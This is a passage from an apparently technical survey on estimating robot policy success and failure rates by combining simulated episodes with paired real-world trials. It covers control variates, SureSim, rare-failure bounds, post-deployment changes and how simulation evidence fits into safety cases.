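If simulated episodes are plentiful, the standard error is √(0.0936/50) = 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. The 50 real trials alone would give √(0.60 × 0.40/50) = 0.069, or 6.9 points. Reaching 4.3 points without simulation would take about 128 real trials.

| Simulated episodes, in addition to 50 pairs | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 points |
| 1,000 | 4.6 points |
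| 10,000 | 4.4 points |
| Unlimited | 4.3 points |

After the first 1,000 simulated episodes, running more gains at most 0.3 points, however many are added. Another 50 pairs would lower the limit from 4.3 to 3.1 points.

The correction can also make the estimate worse. It helps only if the difference between paired real and simulated outcomes varies less than the real outcomes do. When the real and simulated outcomes have the same variance, their correlation must be above 0.5.

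This correlation differs from a correlation across policies, because a simulator can rank five policies correctly without predicting which attempts of any one policy will succeed. Hickok found a correlation of 0.90 across policies, but the paired simulated and real outcomes differed so often that applying this correction to all 225 pairs together would have given a slightly less precise estimate than the real trials alone.

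### Using the simulator only as far as it predicts

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, avoid this problem with control variates, a standard method for making an estimate more precise with the help of a related quantity that is cheaper to measure. For a robot, the estimate is

real success rate ≈ real average + β × (simulated average in the extra episodes − simulated average in the pairs)

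If the paired scenes happen to be unusually easy, the simulated policy does better in them than in the extra episodes. The term in parentheses is then negative and lowers the real average. The factor β determines how much. With β = 1, this is the paired correction from above, and with β = 0 it is the plain average of the real trials. With the best choice of β,

variance = [1 − ρ² × N/(N + n)] × variance from real trials alone

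where ρ is the correlation between the paired outcomes. In the example, ρ is 0.80 and the best β is 0.84, so 50 pairs are worth about 137 real trials instead of 128. If the simulator predicts nothing, β is close to zero and little is lost except the computing time.

### Measured savings

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test with a robot arm. Its method, SureSim, uses prediction-powered inference, a statistical framework that corrects many predictions with a few real measurements. SureSim adds the average real-minus-simulated difference from paired trials to the simulated average, then computes a confidence interval that is valid even for small samples.

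The researchers collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and used a program to build a 3D model of each from a single photograph. A real Franka arm and a simulated copy in ManiSkill tried to pick up the objects and put them on a plate or in a box. The score included partial credit, such as for a grasp without a successful release. The table shows the results for 60 pairs.

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation in the pairs | Real trials saved |
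|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, average over five positions | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, without the hardest position | −0.05 | None |

Comparing the last two rows shows that leaving out one position removed the correlation entirely, so the simulator had mainly predicted that this position was hard. It did not predict which objects would be difficult at the other three. A tester could probably get some of the same gain without a simulator by running a fixed number of real trials at each position.

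The confidence intervals also depend on the assumption that the paired and extra scenes come from the same distribution, which was only approximately true in the experiment. The extra objects came from a different collection of 3D models. If they were easier to grasp than the 120 real ones, the estimate would be too high, and the correction wouldn't account for this because it compares only the paired objects.

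SureSim's saving of 20 to 25 percent of real trials is useful but modest. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, recommends about 100 real trials per reported success rate, which gives an uncertainty of at most ten percentage points in either direction. SureSim would reduce this to 75 to 80 trials.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports a larger improvement for an arm that grasps an E-shaped object. For each of two policies, the experiment used three sets of 20 pairs and 1,000 extra simulated episodes, and compared the estimates with the success rate in 300 real trials.

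| Policy | 20 real trials alone | With simulation | 300 real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% | 65.0% |
| π0 | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% | 60.3% |

Adding the simulation lowered the largest error from 10.0 to 6.0 points for π0.5 and from 5.3 to 3.3 points for π0. The standard deviation of π0.5's three estimates fell from 11.5 to 2.6 points, but 2.6 is almost certainly lower than is typical. With 20 pairs, a standard deviation that low would normally require the simulated and real outcomes to disagree in only 1 or 2 percent of pairs. Three sets per policy are too few to measure the standard deviation reliably.

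Simulation can save many more real trials outside manipulation. *Sim2Val* estimated a self-driving car's average distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections, using 138 pairs of real and simulated scenes and 781 extra simulated scenes. The estimate was as precise as one from 807 real scenes. The simulator reconstructed recorded drives, and its results had a correlation of 0.995 with the real ones. A recorded drive fixes much of what determines this distance, such as where the other cars were, but a recording of a grasp doesn't fix the contact forces in the same way.

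The same method gained almost nothing for a four-legged robot, where the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.07. Luo and colleagues then used 50 of their 200 pairs to train a model that predicts the real result from the simulated one and the commanded velocity. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but left only 150 pairs for the estimate. Overall, the variance fell by about 6 percent in the better of two versions. Achieving this without simulation would have taken about 6 percent more real tests, not the 38 percent they report, because variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests.

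Pairing isn't always possible, for instance when the real trials used an older policy. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to predict real results from whatever data is available, including simulations and tests of earlier policies. It then corrects the network's average prediction using real trials held out from training. Across driving and manipulation, this reduced the variance of the estimate by up to 38.4 percent, equivalent to running at most about 1.6 times as many real trials. The correction removes the network's systematic errors only if the real trials represent the conditions in which the robot will work.

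Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, object that all such methods are still limited mainly by the scarcity of real trials. In their alternative, a collection of simulators predicts before each real trial whether the result will be above or below the current estimate. The more confident the prediction, the more weight the trial gets in the final average. This can reduce the estimate's variance but can also bias it if the weights are related to the results.

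The experiment tested the method on a small arm that moved a bucket to a target, by measuring how far from the target the bucket landed. Most versions of the method came closer to the average miss distance over all 119 trials than an unweighted average of up to 30 trials did. But the 90 test runs were overlapping stretches of those same 119 trials, which contain only about four separate sets of 30. The experiment therefore shows that the method can work, but is weak evidence of how often it does.

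Testers can also run fewer trials by carefully choosing which conditions to test. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses the results so far to choose the next camera position, table height and object position, with a limit of 100 real trials.

### Rare failures

All of these methods estimate averages, and they help least when failures are rare. Suppose the failure rate has to be below 0.1 percent, and the policy never fails in a million simulated episodes. Every real failure happens in a scene where the simulated policy either also fails or succeeds, so

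real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + share of scenes that fail only on the robot

The million episodes make the first term practically zero. The tester can estimate the second term only from the pairs. If none of 50 pairs failed only on the robot, the zero-failure bound on the share of such failures is still about 6 percent. Getting it below 0.1 percent takes 3,000 pairs without such a failure, which is as many real trials as the tester would need without a simulator.

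The standard error formula hides this problem. If all 50 pairs agree, the measured variance of the difference is zero, and with enough simulation the standard error appears to be nearly zero. SureSim's intervals don't rely on that formula, so they avoid this mistake.

An engineer might reasonably think that 6 percent is too pessimistic, especially if the simulator has predicted the results of many similar policies well. The 50 pairs don't support that judgment, which is based on other experience, so a report should state and defend it separately.

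Real trials go further if the tester concentrates them on risky conditions and then weights the results by how common each condition is. According to Mahboob and colleagues, the simulator's main role in this approach is to suggest where to look. In the earlier warehouse example, 2 percent of the cubes are very slippery and the policy drops half of those. A random sample of 100 cubes would include only about two slippery ones. If the tester instead tries 50 slippery and 50 ordinary cubes, and the policy drops 25 of the slippery ones and none of the others, the estimated failure rate is

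0.02 × 25/50 + 0.98 × 0/50 = 1 percent

The slippery cubes contribute a standard error of only 0.14 points, compared with about 1 point for 100 random cubes. But testing 50 ordinary cubes without a failure still leaves an upper bound of about 6 percent on the failure rate of the other 98 percent of the stock, so the method reveals little about unknown dangers.

Averages also give minor and severe failures the same weight. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the mean may not capture safety-critical concerns, and leave measures of the worst outcomes to future work. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues that rare events with severe consequences require repeated exposure and a stated uncertainty, not a single successful demonstration.

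### Changes after deployment

An estimate that is correct at deployment can become wrong if the mix of objects the robot handles changes. If a new supplier raises the share of slippery cubes from 2 to 20 percent, the failure rate in the example rises from 1 to 10 percent, even though the policy, the arm and the simulator stay the same. If someone notices the change, the tester can correct the estimate by reweighting the old results.

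Changes in the robot are harder to correct for. Aljalbout and colleagues list wear and heat among the effects simulators typically leave out. Wear changes a robot's stiffness, backlash and vibration over time, so pairs recorded on a new arm may not represent an old one. The size of this effect is uncertain, and the year-old arm in Lee and colleagues' experiment did about as well as the new one. Aljalbout and colleagues also note that simulated people usually follow predefined movements and react in simple ways, so tests with them are poor evidence of how the robot will perform when a colleague reaches into the tray at the wrong moment.

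Software updates cause the same problem more suddenly, because the old pairs come from a policy that is no longer running. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, warn that retraining can improve a policy's abilities while changing its actions and the signals that trigger an intervention. They want developers to state what must be retested whenever the robot, its sensors, the data or the policy changes.

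When every update is tested, the risk of approving an unsafe policy accumulates. If each test has a 5 percent chance of approving an unsafe policy, and 20 unsafe updates go through independent tests, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 64 percent. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) presents Dejavu, a method that limits the total risk over an unlimited number of updates. One way to do this is to allow a 2.5 percent risk for the first update, 1.25 percent for the second and so on, so that the sum never exceeds 5 percent. In Dejavu, a poor simulator increases the amount of real data needed but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

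Conditions that nobody thought to simulate are the hardest to deal with. Suppose one job in 200 involves a wet tray. If the tester draws 50 real scenes at random from the robot's work, there is a 78 percent chance that none of them has a wet tray. If the tester instead builds the real scenes from the same list of conditions as the simulated ones, and wet trays aren't on the list, none of them will. The simulated and real results could then agree perfectly without revealing the problem.

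### The reality gap in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Kim and colleagues argue that this argument has to address the reality gap, because a policy can keep its success rate on real hardware and still become unsafe. For example, it might place objects just as accurately but exceed the force limit, or an automatic stop might come too late. They want evaluations to record whether each success or failure was safe, which a success checker doesn't do. Peng and colleagues found that simulation predicted safety violations far less well than success, which supports this concern.

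*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) also concludes that guarantees established in simulation offer limited assurance unless a formal link connects the simulated safety measures to the real ones. The paired correction provides such a link if the tester applies it to the harmful event rather than to task success.

Nobody wants to collect real examples of a robot hurting someone. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) calls testing safety in the real world "unsafe by definition." It concludes that safety cases must rely on question-answering tests, simulation and small, statistically careful hardware experiments. It identifies making this evidence trustworthy as the central challenge. It also recommends separate measures for failures of different severity, and continuous evaluation instead of a single test before release.

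A partial solution is to measure something harmless on the real robot that is closely related to the harm. For example, a tester worried about the arm hitting a person's hand can have the arm hit a force sensor 50 times and compare the measured forces with the simulated ones. This would show whether the simulator underestimates the force of a collision, but not how often people put their hands in the way.

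Kim and colleagues cite UL 4600, a standard for autonomous systems, and AMLAS, a process for assuring the safety of machine learning, as ways to structure such an argument. Both organize evidence around explicit claims. Kim and colleagues also name ISO 10218 as a standard for the physical safety of industrial robots, but they don't discuss how much weight any of the three gives to simulated trials. A developer therefore can't infer from their survey that 1,000 simulated episodes without a failure would satisfy any of them.

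Records from deployed robots would be the best check on all of these estimates. Kim and colleagues propose logging near misses, unsafe successes, delayed handovers to a person and unnecessary interventions as well as serious accidents, but they give no failure or intervention rates for deployed manipulators. SureSim and *Beyond Binary Success* used laboratory trials, so their results don't show how accurate such estimates are for robots in daily use.

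Such records would accumulate quickly. A robot that handles one cube every ten seconds completes 3,000 jobs in a little over eight hours, and if none failed, the zero-failure bound would be 0.1 percent. But jobs from a single shift share lighting, camera calibration and perhaps a batch of cubes, so they are not 3,000 independent trials. The same number of jobs spread over several months and sites would be much stronger evidence.

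The log also has to include the total number of jobs, because 12 interventions are a rate of 3% in 400 jobs but 0.03% in 40,000. The number of interventions can differ from the number of failures, because a cautious operator may stop the arm when it would have succeeded, and an inattentive one may miss a dropped cube. Checking a random sample of the jobs on video would show how often each happens.
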